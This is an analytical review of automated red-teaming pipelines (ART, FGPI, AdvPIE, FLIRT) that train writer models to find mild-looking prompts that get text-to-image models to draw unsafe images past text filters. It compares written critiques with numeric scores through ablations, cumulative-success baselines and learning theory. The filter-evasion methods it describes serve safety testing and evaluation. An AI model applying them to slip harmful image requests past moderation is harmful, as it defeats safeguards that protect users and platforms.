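ART acknowledges that large models produced its training data without human review, and that some of the data doesn't fit together properly. It describes checking the data by hand as too expensive, and suggests diluting the bad examples with better ones, such as the contest prompts. Xu and colleagues used the contest prompts, but Llama 3.3 wrote the dialogues around them, and the checks they describe are all automatic.

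In ART's published samples, a small mistake appears in both the training data and the finished system's output. The advice in both the critic's training item and the writer's begins mid-word, with "ase the original prompt". The critic's advice begins with the same fragment in one of the three sample exchanges from the finished system, and with "ase" followed by different words in another. The missing letters do no harm, but anyone who had read a few dozen items would have noticed them. Less visible mistakes could have spread in the same way.

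Errors by the detectors matter more because the detectors determine what goes into the dataset. If all three text detectors miss a veiled insult in a prompt, the prompt stays in the dataset and the writer is trained to imitate it. When the finished writer produces a similar prompt, the same three detectors help judge it and are likely to miss the insult again. The researchers added a fourth text detector to the final judging partly for this reason.

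The image detectors can make the opposite mistake and let in harmless pictures. Because one alarm is enough, three detectors let in more of these than one would. Suppose a search returns 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are truly unsafe, and the detectors catch all 100. Suppose each detector also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless pictures, independently of the others. The share of harmless pictures that get in is then

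$$
1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%
$$

That is about 128 of the 900 harmless pictures, so more than half of the "unsafe" pictures in the dataset would be harmless. These numbers are invented, and *ART* gives no error rates for its filters, but the problem is real whenever most search results are harmless.

ART's one full sample entry may be a case of this. A general detector for inappropriate images flags none of its three pictures. Two detectors for sexual content label all three as sexual, but the probabilities recorded next to the labels range from 0.3% to 38%. *ART* doesn't explain these figures. If they are the probabilities that the pictures are sexual, the entry probably shouldn't be in the dataset. The entry's prompt is also the correct answer in the published writer item, the one that starts with a soldier.

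A bad pair can affect both the critic and the writer. When the pair is used as the target, Llama 3 bases the critic's advice on the pair's prompt, and the writer learns to produce that prompt. FGPI may contain some of the same errors because it takes part of its data from ART and checks it with several of the same image detectors.

The gallery's prompts are also skewed. In ART's data, prompts in the hate category lean towards particular countries and religions, most race-related prompts in the violence and illegal activity categories concern particular races, and celebrities often appear under harassment. The trained system reproduces these patterns. The researchers are unsure how much this matters, because such prompts do expose failures in image models, but a search that keeps finding the easy failures may miss others.

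## Why might a written critique tell the writer more than a score?

ART's training examples gave its writer little reason to follow the critic, so ART is a poor guide to what good advice could achieve. Take the search for rain again, at the point where the target model has drawn the umbrella in bright sunshine. The writer could receive any of four kinds of feedback:

- A pass/fail verdict: "fail". The writer can cross off this prompt, but it has no idea what to try instead.
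- A graded score, such as 0.4. This is only useful if the writer remembers that the previous prompt scored 0.2, in which case it knows that the last change helped.
- A category label, such as "sunshine". The writer learns what it got instead of rain, but not which words caused it.
- A written critique: the umbrella fits, the sun makes it look like a parasol, and a darker scene might help. The writer learns what to keep and what to change, and gets a suggestion.

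### A hidden scene

To quantify the difference, suppose someone is thinking of a scene with an animal, a place, a season and a time of day. Each has five options, so there are $5^4 = 625$ possible scenes. In each trial, the writer proposes a complete scene and gets feedback on it.

| Feedback | Trials needed, at most |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 625 |
| Number of correct attributes | 17 |
| Name of one wrong attribute | 17 |
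| Names of all wrong attributes | 5 |
| Names of all wrong attributes, with the right options | 2 |

If the writer is told only how many attributes are correct, it can change one attribute at a time. If the number rises, the new option is right, and if it falls, the old one was. This takes at most 17 trials, one for the first guess and up to four for the alternatives to each of the four attributes. A writer that works out the last option by elimination needs at most 14. If the critique names every wrong attribute, the writer can change them all at once and needs at most five trials.

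The critique is more useful to the writer than the count because it assesses each attribute separately, while the count combines them. The sentences themselves add nothing here, since a tick or cross for each of the four attributes would also get the writer to the answer in five trials.

To use the count, the writer also has to remember the previous one and compare the two. ART and FGPI have no such memory, so a bare score would give them almost no direction. A critique therefore helps them more than it helps AdvPIE.

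The critic's task is easier in the example than in red-teaming, because whoever chose the hidden scene knows the right answer. A red-team critic can observe that the picture lacks the rain it should show, but it doesn't have the harmless wording that would make the target model draw rain. Its advice is therefore a guess about how the target model will respond.

### When the critic makes mistakes

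Now suppose the critic misjudges each attribute 5% of the time, at random. In the worst case, the writer has to try all five options for every attribute. It then relies on 16 judgements, one for each of the four attributes in each of the first four trials. The chance that all 16 are right is $0.95^{16}$, or about 44%.

The writer can reduce errors by getting several pictures from each prompt, having the critic assess each one, and going with the majority. The last two columns show what is needed to raise the chance of 16 correct judgements to nearly 90%.

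| Critic's error rate | Chance that all 16 judgements are right | Pictures needed per prompt | Total pictures, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 5 |
| 5% | 44% | 3 | 13 |
| 10% | 19% | 5 | 21 |
| 20% | 3% | 13 | 53 |

At an error rate of 10%, the critique needs more pictures than an accurate count, and at 20% it needs about three times as many. The comparison is somewhat biased against the critique, since real scores contain errors too, and a cleverer writer would double-check only the doubtful judgements. On the other hand, a majority vote only helps if the mistakes are independent. If a critic always mistakes dusk for dawn, asking it thirteen times won't correct the error.

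### What an ideal learner gains

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse a learner that chooses an action in each round and receives feedback in words. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. They make three assumptions:

1. Given a possible explanation of how the environment works, the learner can tell how much reward each action would bring. The true explanation is among those it considers.
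2. The learner can check whether an explanation is consistent with the feedback it has received.
3. The feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average the true explanation fits it at least as well as any other.

A problem's "transfer eluder dimension" measures how difficult it is to learn. It is roughly the length of the longest series of actions that could each still surprise the learner. An action can surprise the learner if two explanations both fit the earlier feedback but predict clearly different rewards for that action.

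Their main example closely resembles the hidden scene. The learner has to find a chain of $L$ correct reasoning steps, each with $S$ possibilities. The last column gives the values of their formulas for four steps with five possibilities each. These values show how the difficulty grows and are not exact numbers of trials.

| Feedback | Difficulty grows with | Four steps, five possibilities |
|---|---|---|
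| Whether every step is correct | $S^L$ | 625 |
| Position of the first mistake | $S \times L$ | 20 |
| Correction of the first mistake | $L$ | 4 |
| The whole answer | constant | 1 |

Xu, Nie and colleagues also prove more generally that learning from feedback is no harder than learning from the reward if the feedback separates any two explanations at least as well as their rewards would. This makes sense for an ideal learner, which could extract the score from a critique and ignore the rest.

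Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every explanation that still fits the feedback. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action that looks best under the most optimistic explanation. Over $T$ rounds, its total shortfall compared with always choosing the best action is at most on the order of

$$
T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}
$$

where $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension and $N$ is roughly the number of explanations that the learner can tell apart. For fixed $d$ and $N$, the average shortfall per round shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. That is not much of a guarantee for a search that lasts 50 rounds.

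It is also doubtful that the guarantee covers critic-and-writer pipelines. Xu, Nie and colleagues suspect that no such guarantee exists for a language model that only reads the history and picks its next action. The third assumption may fail too, since a critic that consistently misreads one kind of picture gives biased feedback.

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) studies feedback that may name an unmet requirement, such as "I wanted something from the 90s" in response to a film recommendation. Its algorithm, TRACE, tests each named requirement by generating several answers that meet it, and accepts the requirement only if the feedback on those answers doesn't contradict it.

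If the critic doesn't name requirements, the number that TRACE has to test grows with $H$, the number of candidates. With names, it grows with $K/p$, where $K$ is the number of true requirements and $p$ is the chance that informative feedback reveals a missing one. In the hidden scene, $H$ is 20 and $K$ is 4, so $K/p$ is 8 if $p$ is one half. If $p$ is only one fifth, $K/p$ is 20 and the advantage disappears. This result covers a critic that often gives no useful feedback, but it assumes that the critic never names a false requirement.

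Li and colleagues tested both versions on Mastermind, a game of guessing hidden colours. In games with three positions and 20 possible colours, TRACE with names succeeded 99% of the time, after testing 18 candidates on average. Without names, it succeeded 74% of the time, after testing an average of 51.

The researchers then added false names to a film recommendation task. When half of the names were false, TRACE's success rate fell from 90% to 60%. Versions that immediately accepted every name did far worse. Their best result was 23% without added errors and 8% with them. None of the red-team pipelines has a comparable step for testing the critic's advice before building on it.

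### Evidence from ordinary prompt improvement

Outside safety testing, many systems use feedback to improve prompts, and some resemble a critic paired with a writer. In *Idea2Img* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, writes prompts, chooses the best draft image, criticises it and revises the prompt. For each of 104 image ideas, people chose between three results. With SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, they preferred the image from a human-written prompt 13.5% of the time, the one from GPT-4V's first prompt 29.8%, and the one from the full process, with up to three rounds, 56.7%. With the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the full process beat GPT-4V's first prompt by only 48.1% to 43.3%.

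Idea2Img did not test a version that received a score instead of a critique. Its full process also had more attempts at drawing a good picture, which could explain part of the improvement.

*Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues, 2024) uses scores instead of a written critique. Its system, OPT2I, aims to make images match a user's request more closely. A language model that never sees the images receives the five best prompts so far, with their scores, and writes new ones. The researchers found a single score too coarse, so the language model also receives a separate score for each thing in the request, or the answers to simple questions such as whether the picture contains a bike.

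OPT2I's results are the best support for the objection that a history of scored attempts already implies a direction for revising the prompt. OPT2I beat the same number of random paraphrases in all 12 combinations of models, scoring methods and datasets. But the margin was only 0.3 to 3 percentage points, and the random paraphrases achieved between 77% and 97% of OPT2I's improvement. The history helped, but most of the benefit came from trying many wordings.

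In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared written reflection with reinforcement learning, which relies on scores. In their method, also called GEPA, a language model reads a record of a few attempts, with their scores and comments such as error messages, and rewrites the instructions. On six tasks with a small open model, GEPA averaged 54.9 points and reinforcement learning 48.9, up from 45.2 without either. GEPA used about 3,900 attempts per task on average, and reinforcement learning used 24,000. Reinforcement learning scored higher on competition mathematics, 38 to 32.

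These results are encouraging for written feedback, but the two methods also differ in other ways. GEPA changes the instructions, while reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters. GEPA also has a rule for choosing which earlier prompt to build on. On four of the tasks, it gained 12.4 points with this rule and 6.1 when it always built on the best prompt so far. How a system uses its memory can therefore matter about as much as the feedback.

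A cleaner test keeps the system the same and removes only the extra information. Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *optimize_anything*, which extends GEPA to code and other kinds of text. The system improved a prompt using either a single overall score or that score plus a separate score for each aspect of the answer. With the separate scores, it reached the same level after about 100 attempts instead of 600, and its final result was 86.3 instead of 82.5.

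They also removed the details from the feedback on two programming tasks. When the system received details such as compiler errors and relevant documentation, 32% of its programs for graphics cards ran at least 10% faster than the standard version, compared with 13% when it received only a score. On a geometry problem, the result with only a score was 94% as good as the result with details.

As in the hidden scene, the benefit seems to come from knowing which part failed. But none of these details was the kind of critique used in red-teaming. The separate scores contained no sentences, and compiler errors are more exact than a comment on a picture.

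Adding a written summary to scores can even make results worse. *MoMHa* (2026) reports a test in which a language model improved the software around another model for a text classification task. Its best accuracy was 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with scores and a written summary, and 57.0% with complete records of what had happened. *MoMHa* suggests that the summary probably hid which step had caused a failure. The test covered one artificial task, so the drop of six points could be partly chance, but it shows why the guarantee for an ideal learner may not carry over to a real language model. ART's writer also relies on a summary, the critic's description, and can't check it against the picture.

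It is also unclear how closely models follow the content of feedback. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) found that feedback usually improved prompts more than rewriting without feedback did. Yet performance didn't fall significantly when the researchers used an incorrect validation set. If that result holds up, some of the benefit may come from prompting the model to reconsider, regardless of what the feedback contains. But a statistical test can easily miss a real drop, so this is only a reason for suspicion.

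Li and colleagues provide the clearest sign that writers fail to use good advice. Besides TRACE, they tested three ordinary ways of prompting a language model with four billion parameters, giving it the original comments, a yes/no version of them, or the name of an unmet requirement. The table gives the success rates in a game of twenty questions.

| Method | Original comments | Yes or no | Named requirement |
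|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 12% | 43% | 100% |
| Reflexion (keeps written notes on its failures) | 11% | 29% | 100% |
| Self-Refine (criticises and revises its own answer) | 73% | 19% | 100% |

Across this game and two other tasks, the model did better with yes-or-no feedback than with the original comments in seven of nine comparisons. It did best with the named requirement in all nine. The comments contained useful information, but the model often couldn't extract it.

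Small vision-language models have similar trouble. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with LLaVA-1.5, it failed to identify the right way to improve one image, and in another case repeated the same prompt instead of revising it. All three red-team pipelines use the next version of LLaVA.

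## Does a critique beat a score in red-team experiments?

The cleanest test would compare a written critique with a score alone in an otherwise identical pipeline. None of the ART, FGPI and AdvPIE papers reports exactly that test. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons between ART and FLIRT, which has no critic, and from an experiment that removed parts of AdvPIE's feedback.

### How FLIRT uses a score

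FLIRT's prompt writer is GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters. It receives an instruction and four example prompts, and writes another prompt like them. Mehrabi and colleagues, who presented FLIRT at the EMNLP conference in 2024, wrote the starting examples by hand and chose ones likely to produce unsafe images.

After the target model draws a picture from the new prompt, two image detectors each give a probability that the picture is unsafe. FLIRT adds the two probabilities, so the score runs from 0 to 2. If the detectors flag the picture and the new prompt scores higher than the lowest-scoring example, the prompt replaces that example.

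Suppose the four examples in the search for rain score 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and a new prompt about a cat under an umbrella scores 1.1. The umbrella prompt replaces the one that scored 0.4. The writer never receives the scores, which only determine the examples it gets in the next round.

The score can also cover the wording of the prompt. In the version that rewards non-toxic prompts, a prompt $p$ gets

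$$
s(p) = a(p) + b(p) + 0.5\,\bigl(1 - t(p)\bigr)
$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two detectors' probabilities for the image and $t$ is Perspective API's toxicity rating for the text. For the search for rain, read "toxic" as "mentions rain". A prompt that asks for rain outright might get 1.7 for its image and have $t = 0.9$, for a total of 1.75. The umbrella prompt might get only 1.4 for its image but have $t = 0.1$, for a total of 1.85. The umbrella prompt now wins, although it would lose on the image alone.

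Mehrabi and colleagues also tried two simpler versions that use only a pass/fail verdict. Both add any prompt that produces an unsafe image to the examples, even if the detectors only narrowly flagged the image. One version replaces the oldest example, while the other replaces the most recent addition, so most of its handwritten examples stay. The table gives the share of prompts that produced an unsafe image, whether or not the prompt itself was safe. Each figure is an average over three sets of starting examples, with 1,000 rounds for each.

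| Target model | Verdict, replaces oldest | Verdict, replaces newest | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 54.2% | 63.1% | 85.2% |
| Safe, weak | 61.6% | 61.3% | 79.4% |
| Safe, medium | 54.7% | 49.8% | 90.8% |
| Safe, strong | 67.3% | 38.8% | 84.6% |
| Safe, max | 46.7% | 33.3% | 41.0% |

The graded score did best on four of the five models, so a number can provide useful information that a verdict alone omits. But some of the gain came from repetition. On the medium setting, only 30.8% of the prompts were unique with the graded score, compared with 96.8% when a verdict replaced the newest example. If "unique" means distinct, the graded score produced at most about 308 different successful prompts per 1,000 rounds, and the verdict version produced at least 466. The researchers could increase variety by adding it to the score, but with fewer unsafe images.

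Using a score also seems to work fairly well even when some verdicts are wrong. When Mehrabi and colleagues flipped 20% of the detectors' verdicts at random on plain Stable Diffusion, the share of unsafe images fell from 93.2% to 77.6%. Much of that drop could come from the counting, because if they also used the flipped verdicts for the final count, a true rate of 93.2% would appear as about 76%. FLIRT can work with some wrong verdicts because the prompt writer still has three other examples to imitate when one is bad. In the hidden-scene example, by contrast, a critic with a 20% error rate needed many repeated checks.

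### Three papers compare FLIRT and ART

*ART* leaves FLIRT out of its experiments because the researchers found that all of FLIRT's prompts were openly harmful. The paper attributes this to FLIRT's feedback, which covers only the image. That is a fair description of the basic version, but *ART* doesn't discuss the version with the text reward, which wrote far fewer toxic prompts.

Xu and colleagues ran a version of FLIRT whose score balances unsafe images, variety and toxicity. For each of seven categories, they gave FLIRT four safe prompts that had already produced unsafe images, then ran it for 80 rounds. FLIRT and ART each produced 560 prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The researchers generated five images from each prompt and counted the prompt if any image was unsafe.

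| | FLIRT | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an unsafe image | 392 (70.0%) | 316 (56.4%) |
| Safe prompts | 306 (54.6%) | 519 (92.7%) |
| Safe prompts with an unsafe image | 178 (31.8%) | 285 (50.9%) |
| Share of safe prompts with an unsafe image | 58% | 55% |

FLIRT produced more unsafe images, but ART had far more successes under the full condition. FLIRT's 31.8% is barely above the 28.0% the researchers got by using their 560 gallery prompts unchanged.

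Xu and colleagues argue that FLIRT's simple feedback gives the writer little direction because it doesn't involve understanding the image. But the last row of the table, calculated from their counts, shows that FLIRT's safe prompts were about as likely as ART's to produce an unsafe image. This suggests that FLIRT did worse because nearly half of its prompts failed the text check.

That row may overstate FLIRT's performance, since its starting examples were known successes and some of its safe prompts may be close copies of them. Still, the two systems differ most on the text check, and FLIRT's score was poorly suited to it. The toxicity reward relies on Perspective API, which passed almost all of the contest prompts, while the text judges in this test included Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text. A prompt could therefore earn nearly the full reward for mild wording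 and still fail the text check.

FLIRT was also much less consistent across categories than ART. Counting both safe and unsafe prompts, it produced an unsafe image for 78 of 80 prompts about self-harm but only 14 of 80 about illegal activity, while ART's results ranged from 41 to 51. *ART* says that FLIRT can't adapt to other categories of harm. That is too strong, but FLIRT's performance does seem to depend heavily on the category and perhaps on the four starting examples.

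### FLIRT with a different score

Ma and colleagues tested FLIRT against ART on four open models, after changing FLIRT's score to match AdvPIE's, which subtracts the prompt's harmfulness from the image's. They checked the prompts with OpenAI's moderation service and judged the images mainly with Gemma 3 and LLaVA Guard, a vision-language model trained for safety checks. Gemma also guides AdvPIE's search, but FLIRT beat ART under both judges.

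| Target model | FLIRT, Gemma | ART, Gemma | FLIRT, LLaVA Guard | ART, LLaVA Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 33.3% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 15.9% |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30.0% | 21.4% | 21.1% | 14.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 50.1% | 45.1% | 43.4% | 34.4% |
| FLUX | 49.3% | 43.8% | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Stable Diffusion commercial service | 38.3% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% |

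The last row is different because the commercial service used its own filter, and a prompt counted as safe if the service accepted it. ART led there by one or two percentage points.

A third judge, Google's SafeSearch, flagged so few images that every FLIRT and ART result was below 2%. When three people checked a sample, the two systems were close. When a success required agreement from at least two of them, FLIRT led 6.0% to 2.5% on Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5, and ART led 6.0% to 4.0% on Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 5.5% to 5.0% on FLUX.

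ART was also at a disadvantage that can't be seen in the table's averages. Its models had trained on only seven of the 11 categories of harm that Ma and colleagues tested, and not on deception, politics, public health or spam. The next table separates the two groups for three of the target models, using averages calculated from the published results under Gemma.

| Target model | ART's seven categories: FLIRT | ART's seven categories: ART | Other four: FLIRT | Other four: ART |
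|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 25.3% | 22.5% | 47.1% | 19.2% |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 24.2% | 23.3% | 40.0% | 18.2% |
| Stable Diffusion commercial service | 35.4% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 34.1% |

On the two open models, most of FLIRT's lead comes from categories that ART never trained on. On the seven categories ART did train on, FLIRT is ahead by one to three points, and on the commercial service ART is ahead by eight. LLaVA Guard's verdicts show the same pattern. On the open models, FLIRT therefore seems to roughly match ART on familiar categories and do much better on unfamiliar ones, but it would be generous to say that it beats ART overall.

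Some of those unfamiliar categories also cover mild material, such as elections and voting under politics, or pop-up advertisements under spam. Success at producing these images may have little in common with success at producing violent ones.

### What the score measures

The three papers suggest that FLIRT struggled more because of what its score measured than because it lacked written feedback. A score for the image alone steers the search towards openly harmful prompts. Once the score also covers the prompt, a writer that receives no written feedback can compete with ART, whose critic writes several hundred words each round.

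Ma and colleagues say they changed the score because FLIRT originally rated only the image, but FLIRT's optional text reward already weighted image and text in much the same proportion as the new score. In the formula above, the image can change the score by up to 2 points and the text by up to 0.5, the same four-to-one ratio as AdvPIE's weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the new score used ratings from AdvPIE's critic, as the description suggests, the biggest difference from FLIRT's own text reward was that Gemma rated the prompts instead of Perspective API. This also assumes that the software handles the direction of the text score correctly, which is uncertain, as noted earlier.

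But the two FLIRT setups differed in more than the score. Ma and colleagues gave FLIRT a larger writer, LLaVA-1.6, and removed openly harmful prompts in every round. Xu and colleagues used FLIRT's official software, presumably with its original writer.

The choice of prompt writer can matter a lot. Mehrabi and colleagues replaced GPT-Neo with Falcon, an open model with seven billion parameters, and kept the same scoring method. The share of unsafe images rose from 36.2% to 77.1% on Safe Stable Diffusion's strictest setting, but fell from 93.2% to 82.2% on plain Stable Diffusion. Both changes are larger than most of the differences between FLIRT and ART, so it is hard to tell how much of FLIRT's improvement came from the new score.

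FLIRT also started with an advantage in both tests. Xu and colleagues gave it examples that had already succeeded, and Ma and colleagues used its official starting prompts, which Mehrabi's team wrote to trigger unsafe images. AdvPIE, by comparison, started from harmless prompts.

Critiques may still be useful despite these results, because ART's training made poor use of them. Although a good score can match a poor critique, a better critique might outperform the score.

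### Removing parts of AdvPIE's feedback

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. Ma and colleagues ran one on AdvPIE, using the sexual category on Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1. It comes closer to a fair test than any comparison between FLIRT and ART because it changes one system at a time.

The ablation removed different parts of what AdvPIE's writer receives. The part called "score-based guidance" includes the list of the best earlier prompts.

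| Version | What the writer still receives | Success rate (Gemma) | Prompts that passed moderation | Success among prompts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Everything | 37.7% | 54.8% | 69% |
| Without written reasoning | Image, label, score, category, best earlier prompts | 30.5% | 47.2% | 65% |
| Without structured feedback | Image and previous prompt | 27.3% | 48.3% | 57% |
| Without score-based guidance | Image, label, score, category, written reasoning | 21.8% | 37.8% | 58% |

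The last column is the success rate divided by the share of prompts that passed. The four versions ranked in the same order with LLaVA Guard, at 36.7%, 28.8%, 25.7% and 21.3%.

All four versions kept the token averages, which make words from high-scoring prompts more likely. In the version "without structured feedback", the critic's ratings of each attempt therefore still influenced the choice of words, but the writer could no longer read the critic's assessment. In a separate run, the researchers kept the assessment and turned off the token averages. The success rate fell to 24.5%, slightly below the 27.3% for the version without structured feedback. On this evidence, using scores to adjust word probabilities helped at least as much as giving the writer the critic's assessment.

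The version without written reasoning comes closest to directly comparing a critique with a score. The prompt writer still received the score, the label and the earlier prompts, but not the critic's reasons. The success rate dropped by about seven percentage points, which means that including the reasons produced nearly a quarter more successes.

That figure could underestimate or overestimate the value of a critique. AdvPIE's writer receives the image, so it can detect much of what the critique would cover. The same critique might help a text-only writer like ART's much more. Ma and colleagues also don't specify whether this version lost the critic's description of the image or only its reasons for the rating. But a small drop in a single experiment may be partly due to chance.

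Most of the drop came from fewer prompts passing the text check once the reasons were removed. The prompts that passed were almost as likely to succeed as before. Ma and colleagues report that, under Gemma, the success rate fell by 7.2 points and the share of prompts that passed fell by 7.7. These figures don't support their conclusion that removing the reasons hurt the success rate much more than the share that passed.

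### Why a critique without examples did worst

Removing the guidance lowered the success rate more than removing all the structured feedback, which seems odd. The writer without guidance still had the critic's score and reasons, but it succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the writer that had only the image and its previous prompt.

Ma and colleagues suggest that a writer without earlier successes to imitate drifts towards prompts that either don't work or are too explicit. The results fit the idea that the prompts are too explicit. Among prompts that passed moderation, the two versions did about equally well, at 58% and 57%. The difference between them comes almost entirely from the text check. Without guidance, only 37.8% of prompts passed it, the lowest share of any version.

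A critique could cause this drift. The critic's reasons describe what is unsafe in the picture, and the writer is instructed to use those reasons to raise the score. In the search for rain, the critic might write that the picture is nearly right but needs heavier rain. If the writer takes this literally, it puts "heavier rain" into the next prompt, and the text judge rejects it. The list of earlier successes counteracts this by showing how to suggest rain without mentioning it. Since AdvPIE filters out openly harmful prompts in every round, the list should consist mostly of prompts that got past a text filter.

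A prompt writer that receives no critique has no explicit wording to copy. This would explain why partial feedback can do more harm than none, though no experiment has isolated the effect. The researchers could check this by counting how many words each new prompt takes from the critique.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt writer may have kept the list of earlier prompts in the version without structured feedback. The description implies that the list was removed too, but doesn't say so outright. If the writer kept it, the result would just mean that examples alone work better than a critique alone. The written critique did badly on its own in either case.

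The version without structured feedback did better than both ART and FLIRT, which had success rates of 21.8% and 19.0% in the same category and on the same target model. Its writer received no criticism, but it could look at the image, and scores adjusted its word choice. ART's writer received long written advice. Other differences between the systems may explain the result.

### How far to trust the ablation

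The experiment covers one category, sexual content, and one target model. On that model, FLIRT beat ART on average but lost to it in this category, so the category isn't typical. The critic's reasons may also be especially likely to contain words that a text filter rejects when the content is sexual.

The sample is smaller than it looks. Every percentage in the ablation table fits a total of 600 prompts, which matches the main experiment's 30 starting prompts with 20 rounds each. The full system's 37.7%, for instance, is 226 successes out of 600. But the 20 prompts in each run build on each other, so the 600 results are not independent. A good idea in round 5 may lead to many successes in later rounds, while a run that goes wrong may have none.

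Statisticians correct for this with a factor that depends on how similar the outcomes within a run are. With $m$ prompts per run and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes in the same run, the effective sample size is

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}
$$

Ma and colleagues don't publish results for individual runs, so $\rho$ is unknown. If it is 0.2, the 600 prompts carry about as much information as 600 / 4.8 = 125 independent ones.

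| Part removed | Drop in success rate | Standard error if all 600 were independent | Standard error if $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 7.2 points | 2.7 points | 6.0 points |
| Score-based guidance | 15.8 points | 2.6 points | 5.7 points |

The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance, and a difference of less than about two standard errors is weak evidence. Under this assumption, the effect of the guidance would still be clear, but the effect of the written reasoning would not. The evidence may be somewhat stronger than this, because all the versions probably used the same starting prompts, which would make them easier to compare.

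Adding starting prompts or a few extra versions of the experiment would help more than adding rounds. One version could give the writer only the score, and another could replace the critic's reasons with reasons given for an unrelated image. If the unrelated reasons worked equally well, that would mean the content of the critique has little effect.

### Critiques as explanations

Even if a critique adds nothing to the success rate, it could help developers understand why a prompt went wrong. FLIRT leaves them with prompts, pictures and scores to interpret themselves. *ART* suggests that developers could use its critic's instructions to build better safeguards.

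Xu and colleagues examined the reasons more systematically by collecting the plans that FGPI writes out before each new prompt. They took the plans behind 500 successful prompts and had GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, sort them by strategy. About 60% of the plans included only one strategy, 32% included two, and the rest included three or more. The most common strategy appeared in about 60% of the plans, while the rarest of the five main ones appeared in under 3%.

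The researchers present this as evidence that FGPI can explain its own decisions. But the five strategies come from the list they used to create FGPI's training data, and only 12 of the 500 plans included anything else. So the tally may mostly reflect what FGPI was trained to output.

It also leaves out the failed plans. If the most common strategy appears in 60% of successful plans and 60% of failed ones, a developer can't learn from it what makes a prompt succeed. The strategy would be informative only if it were clearly more common among the successes.

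A stated reason explains a failure only if the new prompt follows the plan and the planned change is what made the image unsafe. Xu and colleagues don't test either condition in their main experiments. FGPI could write a sensible plan and then succeed through a detail that wasn't in it. In the successful rewrite they print as an example, the plan refers to "sensitive terms" and visual descriptions but doesn't specify which detail of the new scene should make the image unsafe.

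Both would be fairly easy to test. To check whether the prompt follows the plan, a researcher could swap in a plan from another run and see whether the new prompt changes to match. To check whether the planned change matters, they could remove it from the prompt and generate more images.

Suppose the prompt "a cat under an umbrella at dusk, street lamps reflected in the pavement" produced a downpour, and the critic attributed the rain to the umbrella. A tester generates 50 images from the full prompt, 50 with the umbrella removed from the prompt and 50 with the reflections removed. If it rains in 30, 28 and 5 of them respectively (these numbers are invented), the critic was wrong and the reflections mattered far more. This test takes only a few minutes of image generation and doesn't require access to the target model's internals.

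AdvPIE's token averages could be used to choose which words to test first. They are a crude measure of how much each word contributed, but they are based on the results of actual attempts, while a critic's reason may be a plausible guess.

A wrong explanation can be worse than none. If the critic blames umbrellas for unwanted rain that is actually caused by wet-looking pavements, a developer might retrain the target model on sunny pictures of umbrellas and still get rain in images with wet-looking pavements.

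## Do more rounds help beyond simply trying again?

A pipeline that doesn't use its critic's feedback will still find more failures the longer it runs, because each round is another chance to find one. Suppose a writer is searching for prompts that produce rain. It ignores all feedback and writes a new prompt each time, and 30% of its prompts work. About half of its runs will have found rain after two attempts, and 97% after ten.

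If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$
1-(1-p)^n
$$

The success rate is cumulative, so it cannot fall as rounds are added. False alarms by the detectors accumulate in the same way. To show that feedback helps, a pipeline's success rate has to rise faster than it would with fresh attempts.

### FGPI's rounds against fresh attempts

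FGPI's published rates are cumulative, because a run ends at its first success and counts as solved from then on. Xu and colleagues report two tests of 560 runs each on Stable Diffusion 2.1. FGPI wrote its own starting prompts in one test and used the gallery prompts in the other. The table compares the results with "fresh attempts" columns, which don't come from the paper. They are calculated from the formula, using the success rate before any feedback as $p$.

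| Rounds of feedback | Prompts tried, at most | FGPI, own starting prompts | Fresh attempts at 33.9% | FGPI, gallery prompts | Fresh attempts at 28.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33.9% | 33.9% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 51.1% | 56.3% | 47.1% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 78.2% | 80.9% | 76.6% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 6 | 87.7% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 11 | not reported | not reported | 98.6% | 97.3% |

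With its own starting prompts, FGPI did slightly worse than the formula at every point. With gallery prompts, it was about three points ahead after three and five rounds.

Even that small lead may not come from feedback. FGPI's first prompts succeeded more often than the gallery's, so a fairer baseline would try the gallery prompt once and then have FGPI write new prompts from scratch. If each new prompt succeeded 33.9% of the time, this baseline would reach 52.5% after one extra attempt, 79.2% after three and 90.9% after five, which is better than FGPI's actual results.

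The share of unsolved runs that each round solves shows the same pattern. Starting from gallery prompts, the first round of feedback solved 27% of the remaining runs, and later rounds solved about 33% each, through round ten. A prompt that FGPI wrote from scratch succeeded 34% of the time. On average, then, rewriting a failed prompt worked about as well as writing a new one from scratch.

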